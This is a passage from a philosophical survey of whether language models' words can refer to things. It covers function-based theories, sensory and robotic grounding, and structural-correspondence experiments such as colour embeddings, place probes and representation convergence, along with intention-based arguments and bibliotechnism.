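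A function theory can answer two of Søgaard's puzzles fairly simply. A copied file has its weights because of the training that shaped the original, so it can inherit the original's functions, as offspring inherit their parents'. Training that changes nothing can also count as selection, since natural selection often preserves a trait by eliminating variants that do worse. If the chatbot's weights stayed the same because raters approved of its answers, and would have changed if they had disapproved, post-training could have given its states a function without altering them.

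The theory still has the awkward consequence that identical models can differ in what their states represent. Identical models behave identically, so this difference cannot explain any difference in what they do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) points out that researchers who look inside models usually want to explain how the models perform, and predict how they will fail, at the tasks people use them for now. It proposes *deployment functions*, which depend on what people design, deploy or use a system to do. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, whatever its training rewarded. A state inside it has the function of tracking a fact if tracking that fact helps the chatbot answer questions.

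Under this proposal, a state can have a function even if nobody knows about it. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater partly because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them still counts as a function of the minerals because it helps the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

On this proposal, identical models that people use in the same way can have the same content, and the criticism that a model "only predicts text" is much weaker. But Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted meaning that doesn't depend on people interpreting the model, and deployment functions depend on human purposes. If one company used a model to answer questions and another used the same model to write fairy tales, a state might have the function of tracking facts about wolves in one copy but not in the other. Deployment functions therefore don't entirely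 answer Søgaard's objection, although differences in content between identical models would now depend on how people use each copy.

### Why a camera or a body may not help

If text-only training can give internal states the right functions, then images and bodies are not necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these are not sufficient either. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with their captions. This training connects words to pictures, which is sensorimotor grounding, but they see no clear reason for it to favour states that track anything in the world beyond what the matching task requires.

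This judgment of CLIP seems too strict, given what they say about text. Dogs appear in photographs from many angles and in many kinds of light, and captions describe them in many ways. A state that tracked whether a dog was present would be an economical way to match the photographs with their captions. If economy can give a function to states in a network that predicts game moves, it is unclear why it could not do so in CLIP.

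Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about bodies is more persuasive. In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and separate software carries them out. The language model's weights stay the same whether the robot succeeds or fails, so attaching a robot gives the model's states no new function. RT-2, by contrast, starts from a model of images and text and then learns to produce robot actions that achieve goals. They say the same of newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the robot perceives with what it does and whether the action succeeds. In these systems, training can favour a state because it helps the robot pick up the right object.

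### Reference as a profile

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of Coelho Mollo and Millière's approach but thinks it is too simple to treat reference, as the discussion has so far, as a single link that a state either has or lacks. Someone may connect "Paris" with the Louvre, the government of France or a childhood holiday, and different connections matter in different conversations. Rhee calls the organised set of these connections a *referential profile*. It includes the ability to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, to accept corrections and to recognise the same city under different descriptions. People build such profiles partly from perception and memory, whereas a language model could have only a derivative version, drawn from the traces that people's profiles leave in text.

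Rhee also describes how training could store a profile across many weights. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is a token's probability, the slope of the penalty with respect to that token's score is p − 1 for the correct token and p for every other. Suppose the training text is "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1 (invented figures). The slopes are −0.4 and 0.1, so training raises the score of "France" and lowers that of "Texas". In a sentence about Paris, Texas, it would do the opposite. Over many sentences, the model learns to use the surrounding words to select the relevant part of the profile.

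As evidence that models form such profiles, Rhee cites an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found an internal feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model's answers turned towards the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes and isn't just a label that researchers attached to a pattern. Rhee also cites work identifying neurons that help BERT, an earlier language model, express particular facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

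The idea of a profile makes it easier to say that a model shares some of what we have when we refer to Paris and lacks the rest. But it doesn't by itself determine what the profile is about, because strengthening the bridge feature would change the model's answers in the same way even if the feature tracked only how people write about the bridge. Rhee traces the connection back through the training text to people's dealings with the world, so the account still relies on inheritance from human speakers.

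Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states are about the world but don't match human concepts. Training favours states that help a model predict text or earn rewards, and these may divide up the world differently from how we do. When researchers label a feature "Golden Gate Bridge", the label may therefore be only the nearest English equivalent of what the feature represents.

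## The case that matching structure can link words to things

According to the theories just discussed, what a model's internal state is about depends on how training produced it or on how people use the model. Søgaard looks instead at how the states are arranged. Suppose you have a map of France that shows the towns as unnamed dots, and a separate table of distances between named towns. You could work out which dot is Lyon by assigning the names to the dots so that the distances match. Similarly, if the distances among a model's words match the distances among things, or among people's perceptions of things, you should be able to line up the two patterns and find which word goes with which thing.

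A *structural correspondence* is a match between the relations among representations and the relations among the things they represent. The individual items don't have to resemble each other. A model's embedding of "orange" has no colour, but it may lie nearer to the embedding of "red" than to that of "blue", just as orange looks more like red than like blue. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, calls this second-order similarity. He thinks it arises because a large body of text mirrors the world, since the people who wrote it see and handle the things they write about. He says a model that learns the world's structure from their writing has indirect causal grounding, a connection to the world that runs through human speakers.

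Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that we should treat the question as empirical. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning requires a link to perception, so she proposes comparing a text-only model's representations with those of a system that can perceive. If some mapping between the two preserved every concept and relation, any computation over one system's representations could in principle give the same result over the other's, and it would be hard to say what the text-only model lacked. If the representations differed, data about people could show which better modeled the human mind.

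Researchers make this comparison in several ways, some of which show more than others. If they already know which word goes with which thing, they can measure how well the two patterns agree. They can use some known pairs to line up the patterns and then predict the rest. Or they can try to find the pairs from the patterns alone, as Bender and Koller's imagined model would have to do with its text and unlabelled photographs.

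### Colours, directions and places

Colour makes a convenient test because psychologists have measured how similar different shades look. CIELAB, a standard colour space, gives each shade three coordinates, so that the distance between two shades reflects how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a survey in which 51 English speakers named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the coordinates of the chips given that name. They then took embeddings of the same 18 words from BERT and two similar models, which learn from text by filling in gaps or spotting replaced words. In one version, they put every colour word into the same simple sentences so that differences in context could not affect the result.

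Eighteen colours make 153 pairs. One can rank these pairs by how alike their embeddings are and again by how alike the colours look, then compare the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 with the simple sentences, which means that about 62% of comparisons agreed, compared with 50% by chance. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours among the names, the correlation was no longer significant. Text therefore carries some of the layout of colour, but only roughly. An older and much simpler method that gives each word one fixed embedding scored 0.23.

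They also fitted a linear map, a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, to predict a chip's coordinates from the embeddings of the names people gave it. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of rankings, which involves no fitting, although the result looks far more impressive. BERT's map explained about three-quarters more of the variation than the same method did with shuffled chips. But there were only 18 names for 330 chips, so a test chip's names had usually appeared in the data used for fitting. Almost any 18 distinct lists of numbers might have done well, because the fitting could match each name to its place. Simple counts of neighbouring words scored nearly as high, at 0.70 to 0.72.

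Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model that is shown what a few words refer to can work out what related words refer to, just as someone who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. They wrote small worlds as text, for example a grid of 0s with a single 1 in the top right corner for "northeast", and represented colours by their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light. They showed GPT-3 examples of some words, such as "north" and "east", and then tested it on others, such as "south" and "west". In the colour test, most of the examples were reds and pinks, and the questions were about distant colours such as navy blue.

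Tables of colour codes are common on the web, so GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds, so that every example labelled "north" might point east. A model that relies on the relations between the words should still succeed after a rotation, but should fail if the labels are scrambled at random. The table gives the share of unseen words for which GPT-3's most probable answer was right.

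| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Scrambled world | Guessing among the words tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | about 0% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so memory cannot explain its success. The smaller GPT-2 models did about as well as guessing on directions. GPT-3's scores were modest, and the marking was generous, because "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". This may be why GPT-3 got 11% of the colours right even when they were scrambled.

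GPT-3 learned that "north" meant east in a rotated world about as easily as it learned the word's usual meaning, because the compass words are related to each other in the same way whether or not the world is rotated. Their structure alone did not determine which way north was, so the prompt had to include examples that showed it.

Places on a map have a less regular structure. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 base models and recorded the models' internal numbers at the end of each name. They fitted a *probe*, a linear map from those numbers to latitude and longitude, and tested it on places they had left out. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in location. The same method explained 84% of the variation in the year of death of historical figures, but only 36% of the variation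 in location within New York City, where many of the places are obscure.

A probe can add knowledge that the model lacks. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are and put every place in the middle of the right one. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to get the missing countries' relative positions right but not their absolute positions. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the map-like arrangement, which is what matters for the claim about structure, belongs to the model, while the conversion into latitude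 and longitude belongs to the probe.

### Matching words with pictures

Colours and places are favourable cases because they have an obvious geometry. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison between four families of language models and three kinds of vision model. They found that the language models' representations partly converge towards the structure of the vision models'. The match depended on how common a word is, how many senses it has and how widely its representations are spread out. A word like "bank" is hard to match with one kind of picture because its embedding reflects more than one sense.

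Pavlick describes related work in which she and her colleagues used a linear map to feed pictures to a text-only language model, which then wrote captions. This worked to some extent even with a vision model that had learned from pictures without labels. The captions were roughly right, but the language model might write "baseball bat" for a tennis racket. Such mistakes suggest that the two models' representations match better for broad categories than for specific objects.

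All of these experiments use known pairs of some sort. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no such pairs in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, though only for text. Their program, vec2vec, translates one model's embeddings of whole passages into another's. It trains on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. One network translates, and a second is trained to distinguish the translations from real embeddings, which pushes the first to produce realistic ones. Realistic translations could still correspond to the wrong passages, so training also penalises the translator if translating there and back does not recover the original embedding, or if translation changes how similar the embeddings are to one another.

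Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether it was closest to the right passage out of 8,192. For most pairs of models, the success rate was over 90%. When they removed the penalty for changing similarities, the rate for one pair fell from 91% to zero, so the method does seem to depend on the pattern of similarities. It was less reliable further from its training data. On medical records, the rate for one pair fell from 84% to 1%. Translations to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, had success rates from 0 to 72%. Even those tests used CLIP's embeddings of text, so the results show that different models organise text alike but provide little evidence about whether that organisation matches anything outside text.

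*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that is the closest to Bender and Koller's example with unlabelled photographs. Schnaus and colleagues matched words with categories of pictures by comparing the distances within each set, without using any word-picture pairs. Ten words can go with ten categories in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best-fitting arrangement was up to 100% correct. Using a faster method to classify individual pictures, they got 51.1% right on a standard ten-category set, where guessing would give 10%.

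For a small set of categories, a system in this position does have evidence to use, contrary to what Bender and Koller thought. But the experiment is much easier than their example, which involved answering questions about individual pictures. The researchers also chose ten words and ten categories that they knew belonged together. Someone starting with a whole language and unsorted photographs would first have to find out which words have matching pictures.

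### Whether models converge on one representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for such matches in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compare text and images to the shadows that prisoners see in Plato's cave, all cast by a single world, and propose that models converge on the same statistical model of that world as they improve. They expect this because few representations serve many tasks well, larger networks are more likely to find them, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

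They prove a version of this for an idealised world. Suppose red appears in a tenth of all scenes, and so does orange, but orange appears in four-tenths of the scenes that contain red (invented figures). Seeing red then makes orange four times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio, here ln 4 or about 1.39, is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two colours. Certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up with embeddings f for which

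f(a)·f(b) = ln [P(a | b) / P(a)] + a constant.

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the ratio is the same whether we count events, pictures or descriptions, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions arrive at the same pattern. Real text doesn't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and that no picture readily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

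Their main evidence uses pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours according to a vision model, found the nearest neighbours of its caption according to a language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater with better language models and with fuller captions. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1. If each list holds ten items out of about a thousand, chance gives roughly 0.01, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of each list differs. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

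Later tests have narrowed the claim. Larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared the scores with those for randomly paired inputs. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures of the overall arrangement, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports a link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models only for the nearest-neighbour measure.

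Even that agreement depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the test with a million picture-caption pairs instead of 1,024. In a small collection, a terrier's nearest neighbours may be whatever other dogs it contains. In a collection with thousands of dogs, two models have to agree about much finer resemblances. The overlap between their nearest neighbours was only about 1%, though still far above chance, and better language models had a much weaker advantage. The paper describes this as partial, coarse agreement, which fits the captions that confused a racket with a bat.

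You and colleagues argued in 2026 that vision and language models do share some global structure. They compared the models' *minimum spanning trees*, which join all the points in a space using the smallest total length of links. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that such a tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and finds that these links make up about 88% of the links the two kinds of model share. Most of this global agreement is therefore, again, agreement about near neighbours.

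Other results are more favourable. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models converge on distinctions of meaning that match human judgments. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that newer and more capable language models still align better with vision models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. A text-only model and a vision-only model could align more closely than the two halves of a system trained to connect pictures with text, though they aligned much less closely than two language models or two vision models do.

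There is good evidence that language and vision models partly agree, but much weaker evidence that they are approaching a single representation of reality. Ramidi and Scharp accept the agreement but reject this second, Platonic claim. People on Earth took the photographs and wrote the text, so the shared structure may reflect human bodies, habits and surroundings. That possibility is less of a problem for reference than for the Platonic claim, because a structure that reflected only how the world appears to people could still help match our words with the things we use them for.

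### Newman's objection

The question of whether structure can determine what a representation is about predates computers. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that we know the physical world beyond our perceptions only by its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any structure can be found in any collection with enough members.

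Suppose we know only that A, B and C stand in some relation with the structure of "A is bigger than B, and B is bigger than C". Any three objects fit this description, even a spoon, a cloud and a piano. We can order them by size, by weight, alphabetically or just by listing them, and some relation fits each of the six possible orders. So we can't use the description to work out which three objects it describes. If a model's words had only this kind of structure, we could match them with anything.

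Søgaard answers that we cannot choose the relation, because the distance between embeddings is fixed. With a fixed measure, a few relations can rule out every matching but one. Suppose the distances between four words are as follows, and four towns lie the same distances apart in kilometres.

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | – | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| x | 3 | – | 5 | 8.5 |
| y | 4 | 5 | – | 7.2 |
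| z | 10 | 8.5 | 7.2 | – |

There are 24 ways to match the four words with the four towns. The words w and x must go with the two towns that are 3 kilometres apart, and w and y with the two that are 4 kilometres apart. Only one town belongs to both pairs, so w must go with that town. Then x and y go with the other town in their respective pairs, and z goes with the town left over. Any other matching would get some distance wrong. More words bring many more constraints, since there are 153 distances between 18 words and 499,500 between 1,000 words.

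This works because all six distances differ. If the four towns were at the corners of a square, eight of the 24 matchings would fit equally well. North, east, south and west form a square, which is why GPT-3 could accept a rotated compass. The earlier discussion of Piantadosi and Hill raised the hope that a language has enough irregular relations to rule out every wrong matching. That hope is more plausible for words with measured distances than for a truth table.

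Still, this answers only part of Newman's objection. The model's distances are fixed, but we have to choose which relations in the world to compare them with. The towns fit if we measure in a straight line, but might not if we measure by travelling time. If any relation were allowed, we could invent "distances" between four spoons that fit the words perfectly. Søgaard requires the relations to be interpretable, such as distance in time or being a kind of something, but people do the interpreting, so their understanding seems to help fix the match.

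Real matches are also far from perfect. Søgaard says that a model's picture of the world is at best *homomorphic* to it, meaning that the picture keeps some of the world's structure but may lump different things together. When the fit is loose, a wrong matching may fit as well as the right one. One can measure how often this happens, and the experiment with ten categories of pictures suggests that matching by loose structure can do much better than chance but still be wrong about half the time.

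### Whether the model uses the match

A natural way to limit which relations count is to ask which ones matter to the system. If the cracks in a pavement happened to match the streets of Paris, nobody would call them a map. But a tourist who measures distances on a map before choosing a route depends on the match between the map and the streets. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who helped develop teleosemantics, calls a correspondence *exploitable* if the system is sensitive to the relations among its representations and if the corresponding relations in the world are significant to it. On his account, representations are about the world only if the correspondence also plays an "unmediated" role in explaining the system's success, which means it explains the success directly, as the accuracy of the map explains why the tourist arrives.

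Søgaard thinks language models meet these conditions. The models use the relations between embeddings to draw inferences, and he cites a study in which they completed abstract relations by simply adding vectors, much as word2vec gets from "king" to "queen". He also cites several studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of fact databases or of models of other languages.

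The evidence that models use these relations is fairly strong, but a correlation between good structure and good performance doesn't show that the structure explains the performance, because better training could improve both. A more convincing test would disturb the structure and see whether the predicted mistakes follow. Søgaard accepts that disturbing the structure should reduce performance if it has this function. Gurnee and Tegmark took a step toward such a test. They found individual neurons whose activity tracks location or date, and used simple interventions to check that these neurons matter to how the model handles space and time.

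It also matters which errors have consequences for a text-only model. A tourist gets lost if the map is wrong about the streets, whereas a base model is penalized only if it is wrong about the text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a similar criticism of the convergence studies. Measures of how representations vary together cannot separate what a state represents from other things that vary with it, so the paper recommends studying what a system uses its representations to do.

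The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that Shea's condition can determine what a state is about. Which explanation counts as direct seems to depend on which one we find simplest, and she thinks what a representation means shouldn't depend on which explanations we prefer. Too many correspondences would also meet the condition. She would rely on proper functions instead, which brings back the disputes over training and history that the appeal to structure seemed to avoid.

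### Another representation, or the world

Most of these experiments compare a language model with another representation, such as CIELAB coordinates or the states of a vision model, so Søgaard claims only the weak kind of referential semantics for language models. He adds that people have direct access only to the world as it appears to them, not to the world itself. If so, a link to a good representation of the world may be the most anyone can have.

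That seems too quick. A photograph of a dog exists because a dog was in front of the camera, and a person's perception of a dog has a similar cause. If the word "dog" lines up with a vision model's state for dogs, we can trace a connection from the word to the state, and from the state through the camera to dogs. In the experiments, though, the researchers line them up. A text-only model has no pictures and never makes the comparison. Its structure makes the comparison possible, just as the table of distances makes it possible to name the dots on the map of France, but that possible use doesn't make the table about France. If it is already about France, that is because somebody measured the distances there.

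Lyre can accept this, because he thinks people's contact with the world puts the structure into the text. Structure alone also can't separate things that look and behave alike. A vision model would respond to water and to Twin Earth's XYZ in the same way, and so would any language model that matched it. Søgaard responds to such cases by suggesting that structure naturally fixes the reference of words like "red", while chains of speakers fix the reference of proper names. This is plausible for names, since two towns can have similar neighbours and histories, and people distinguish them by where they got the names.

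In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare a language to a codebook that a community shares, in which each word is an index to an entry. Text shows how the entries are related, so a model can learn which are similar and how they combine. What the senses put into an entry isn't in the text, and the model has to infer it from the neighbouring entries, as people born blind do when they learn about colour from conversation. On this view, a model could learn how all the colour words are related and still lack part of what "red" means to someone who sees it. Its knowledge of red would be incomplete, but its word "red" could still refer to the colour.

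Lyre thinks such gaps are a matter of degree. He imagines Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with books, newspapers, a radio and a telephone, but no pictures. We could give him pictures, then let him see the world directly, and finally let him move about and handle things. At each stage his words would connect more directly to what they are about. Lyre thinks today's text-only models are in Papageno's original position and have an elementary understanding. But even in the bare room Papageno has a body. He can feel the walls, hear voices and get hungry, so he starts with some things to match his words to, while a text-only model has none.

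## Whether a speaker must intend, or answer for, what it says

Some philosophers would deny that a model says anything when it produces the word "bread", even if the word is connected with bread by its history, its role or its place in a structure. They think saying something takes a speaker, but they disagree about what makes something a speaker. Some think a speaker must intend to get something across. Papageno has such an intention when he telephones to ask for bread, because however little he knows about bread, he wants some and means the person at the other end to understand that. Others think a speaker must have a position among other people, who can ask you to defend what you said and hold it against you if you can't.

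### The argument from intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words used on a particular occasion have a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models have no such intentions. They conclude that a model's output means nothing, however useful it is. Bender and Koller also defined meaning in terms of intentions, but they asked whether a model could learn to recover other people's intentions rather than whether it has any of its own.

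Their main example is a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She has glimpsed something there and taken it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally suppose she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners reasonably took it the other way.

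Many sentences similarly allow more than one reading. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman might be wearing the glasses and either might own them. If Malik is five and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. A human speaker's intention determines which reading is correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing determines this when a model produces the sentence, so there is no fact about what the model has said.

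In these cases, the speaker's intention determines which of several existing English meanings applies, so a model might still use unambiguous words meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in response that a string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so even which language is being used depends on the speaker. But intention isn't always enough, since Sita can't use "boot" for the back of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to think anyone there will understand.

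Nobody thinks about conventions every time they speak, and small children speak well without knowing what a convention is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only *implicit* attitudes. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. On their view, she intends the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat".

This is a modest requirement, and a neural network might seem able to meet it. They give several reasons for thinking that language models don't:

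- Software splits text into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, so the model loses information about which pieces have a meaning.
- The token "bat" gets the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same type of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for words.
- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so any implicit intentions would be about tokens.
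- Someone who asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University gets an answer that starts from her beliefs about trains. A model picks one token at a time, partly by chance, and may give incompatible answers to the same question.

The point about "bat" is the weakest of these, because it applies only to the numbers a model starts from. Current models then separate the senses of such words, as they do with "bank". The argument from training resembles the redescription fallacy, since the training objective doesn't determine how a network meets it. The argument from chance isn't decisive either, because a developer can set a model to always choose the most probable token.

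The comparison with Sita is more serious because it concerns how an answer comes about. But it is a claim about what happens inside a network, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it only by describing the general procedure for generating text. Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning depends on relations among internal states, which we can't infer from the training task, and the same seems to apply to implicit intentions. Suppose a state inside the model settled which train it would recommend before it had chosen any words, and altering that state altered the recommendation. The model would then have planned what to claim, which comes close to an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the state was about trains, but they would then be relying on a theory of reference rather than on a missing intention.

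### Thick and thin intentions

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two versions of the demand for an intention. On the *thick* version, a word refers to something only if the speaker intends it to refer to whatever fits some of their substantial beliefs. Luke is a counterexample, because his word "Peano" refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead.

On the *thin* version, the speaker needs only a general intention to be part of a linguistic community, and may be unable to put that intention into words. Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument either way on whether language models can have such an intention.

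Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to speak English wouldn't settle which kind of bat Sita meant. They also cite Kripke's own condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. This intention can also be minimal. On their account, Luke defers to the article because he acquired a concept of Peano by reading it, and that concept now leads him to write "Peano". If he later gave the name to a pet, a different concept would explain his use of it for the pet.

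The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, since neither requires Luke to think consciously about deferring. They disagree about whether a model has anything that functions as Luke's concept does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one initial list of numbers for the name. If a famous boxer is the main source of that list, then on their view the model will refer to him even in a letter telling a different Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection if the initial numbers alone determine whom the name refers to, but a weaker one if the rest of the letter also counts, since the model's later representation of the name depends on the account number and address around it.

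Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer conceptual role theory by arguing that following the right rules for "and" isn't enough to give the word its meaning, because an electrical gate can follow the same pattern. The rules do so only if "and" joins claims that can be true or false. The two conclude that because a model's sentences make no claims, its "and" has nothing to join.

This adds little to their main argument, because it assumes that the sentences on either side of "and" are already meaningless. Someone who thinks conceptual roles can give a sentence meaning will expect "and" and the sentences it joins to acquire their roles together, much as Block learned "force" and "mass" together.

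If model output is meaningless, we need to explain why it seems to make sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, you take "bat" to mean the animal because the other reading would be useless. They call the meaning that readers supply *ersatz meaning*, and they accept that people can learn true things this way.

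### Using a convention without the intention behind it

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod accepts that language models may have no mental states that are about anything, but argues that their words can still be meaningful because words belong to a language that exists before any particular speaker uses it. Drawing on the philosopher Emma Borg, Grindrod suggests that intentions may be necessary to establish a convention but not every time somebody follows it. For example, someone had to decide that a red traffic light would mean stop, but a light can now mean this without intending anything.

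Grindrod uses two existing theories to show how this could work. In his later work, Gareth Evans described a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with a name. *Producers* can deal directly with the thing named, so they can add to the information or correct it. *Consumers* rely on what producers have supplied. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod proposes that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. As evidence that models store the relevant information, Grindrod cites tests in which they had to identify what kind of thing a name stands for, such as the person, place and organisation named in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS".

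The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, holds that people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Statements survive because they give hearers true beliefs often enough for both sides to keep using them. A word gets its meaning from this history of usefulness, whatever the speaker has in mind. The ants' trail has no such meaning, because the usefulness of English words had no part in producing it. Grindrod argues that a model's words do have such meaning, because training gave the model a detailed analysis of when people use them, and this analysis helps explain why it writes a particular word. A program that chose each word by looking only at the one before would have learned from the same history, but too crudely for a word's usefulness to explain much about why the program chose it.

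Evans required speakers to show an intention to join a particular naming practice, mainly to deal with ambiguous names. Grindrod drops this requirement, which brings back the problem of the bat. Grindrod mentions the suggestion that later events, such as how a conversation continues, can settle what an earlier word referred to. Grindrod also concedes that words like "that" need more work. Theories that don't appeal to the speaker's intention usually rely on pointing, tone of voice or what people can see, and a language model has little access to any of these.

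Sita's case is less damaging to this position than it looks. It suggests that a speaker's intention overrules the context when the two conflict. If a model has no intentions, there is no such conflict, and the context might settle what a word means. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals, for example, everything in the conversation indicates that "bat" means the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the stronger claim that context can never settle a meaning by itself, and Sita's mistake doesn't establish that.

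### Borrowed meaning and invented names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology like libraries and printing presses. They call their version *bibliotechnism*. On this view, a model passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Its words can have only *derivative* meaning, borrowed from text that somebody meant. A photocopy also has derivative meaning. If the wind blows a page into a faulty photocopier that is running, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make a copy.

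Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and it is less obvious where those could borrow their meaning. Lederman and Mahowald approach this through simpler programs. One copies single words at random from human text. Each "Shakespeare" it produces refers to the poet, but if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be an accident, like sand blown into the shape of writing. Another program replaces the name in a human-written sentence, which might give "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps new, but it seems meaningful because both its words and the way they fit together come from people.

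A language model is like the name-swapping program if some feature of its training text governs how it puts words together. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that this feature is *intelligibility*. A sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Their rough test is whether a model that writes intelligible text would have written gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

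Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English and write the same sentences. But speakers of English* would understand its texts, so the example changes what the sentences mean without making them unintelligible. A photocopier would also produce identical copies of identical pages in the two languages, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. If meaning comes from a text's history, the two models' sentences should differ in meaning for the same reason that "water" means different things on Earth and Twin Earth.

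It is harder to dismiss their other complaint, that a photocopier reproduces the author's text unchanged, whereas a language model breaks text up and builds something new from it. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* with enough errors would no longer convey what she meant. Lederman and Mahowald's name-swapper shows that a text can keep its meaning after some alteration, but it doesn't show how much alteration is too much.

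Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a different problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about the person without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed after the Terror. They take this to be Robespierre. If nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, the name can't have borrowed its reference from the training text. In a purer version of the test, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to the picture or its parts before, because they didn't exist. Lederman and Mahowald expected that models could do this, but they don't report a trial.

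Someone else's intentions might supply the reference, and they consider four candidates.

| Whose intentions | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
| The people who rated answers in post-training | Models without this training could probably do the task well enough too |
| The model's creators, as when a thermometer shows a temperature nobody has ever thought about | Two teams might build the same model, one for conversation and one only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only one model's words referred |
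| The user who wrote the prompt | A program that strings words together at random might produce the same prompt by chance |
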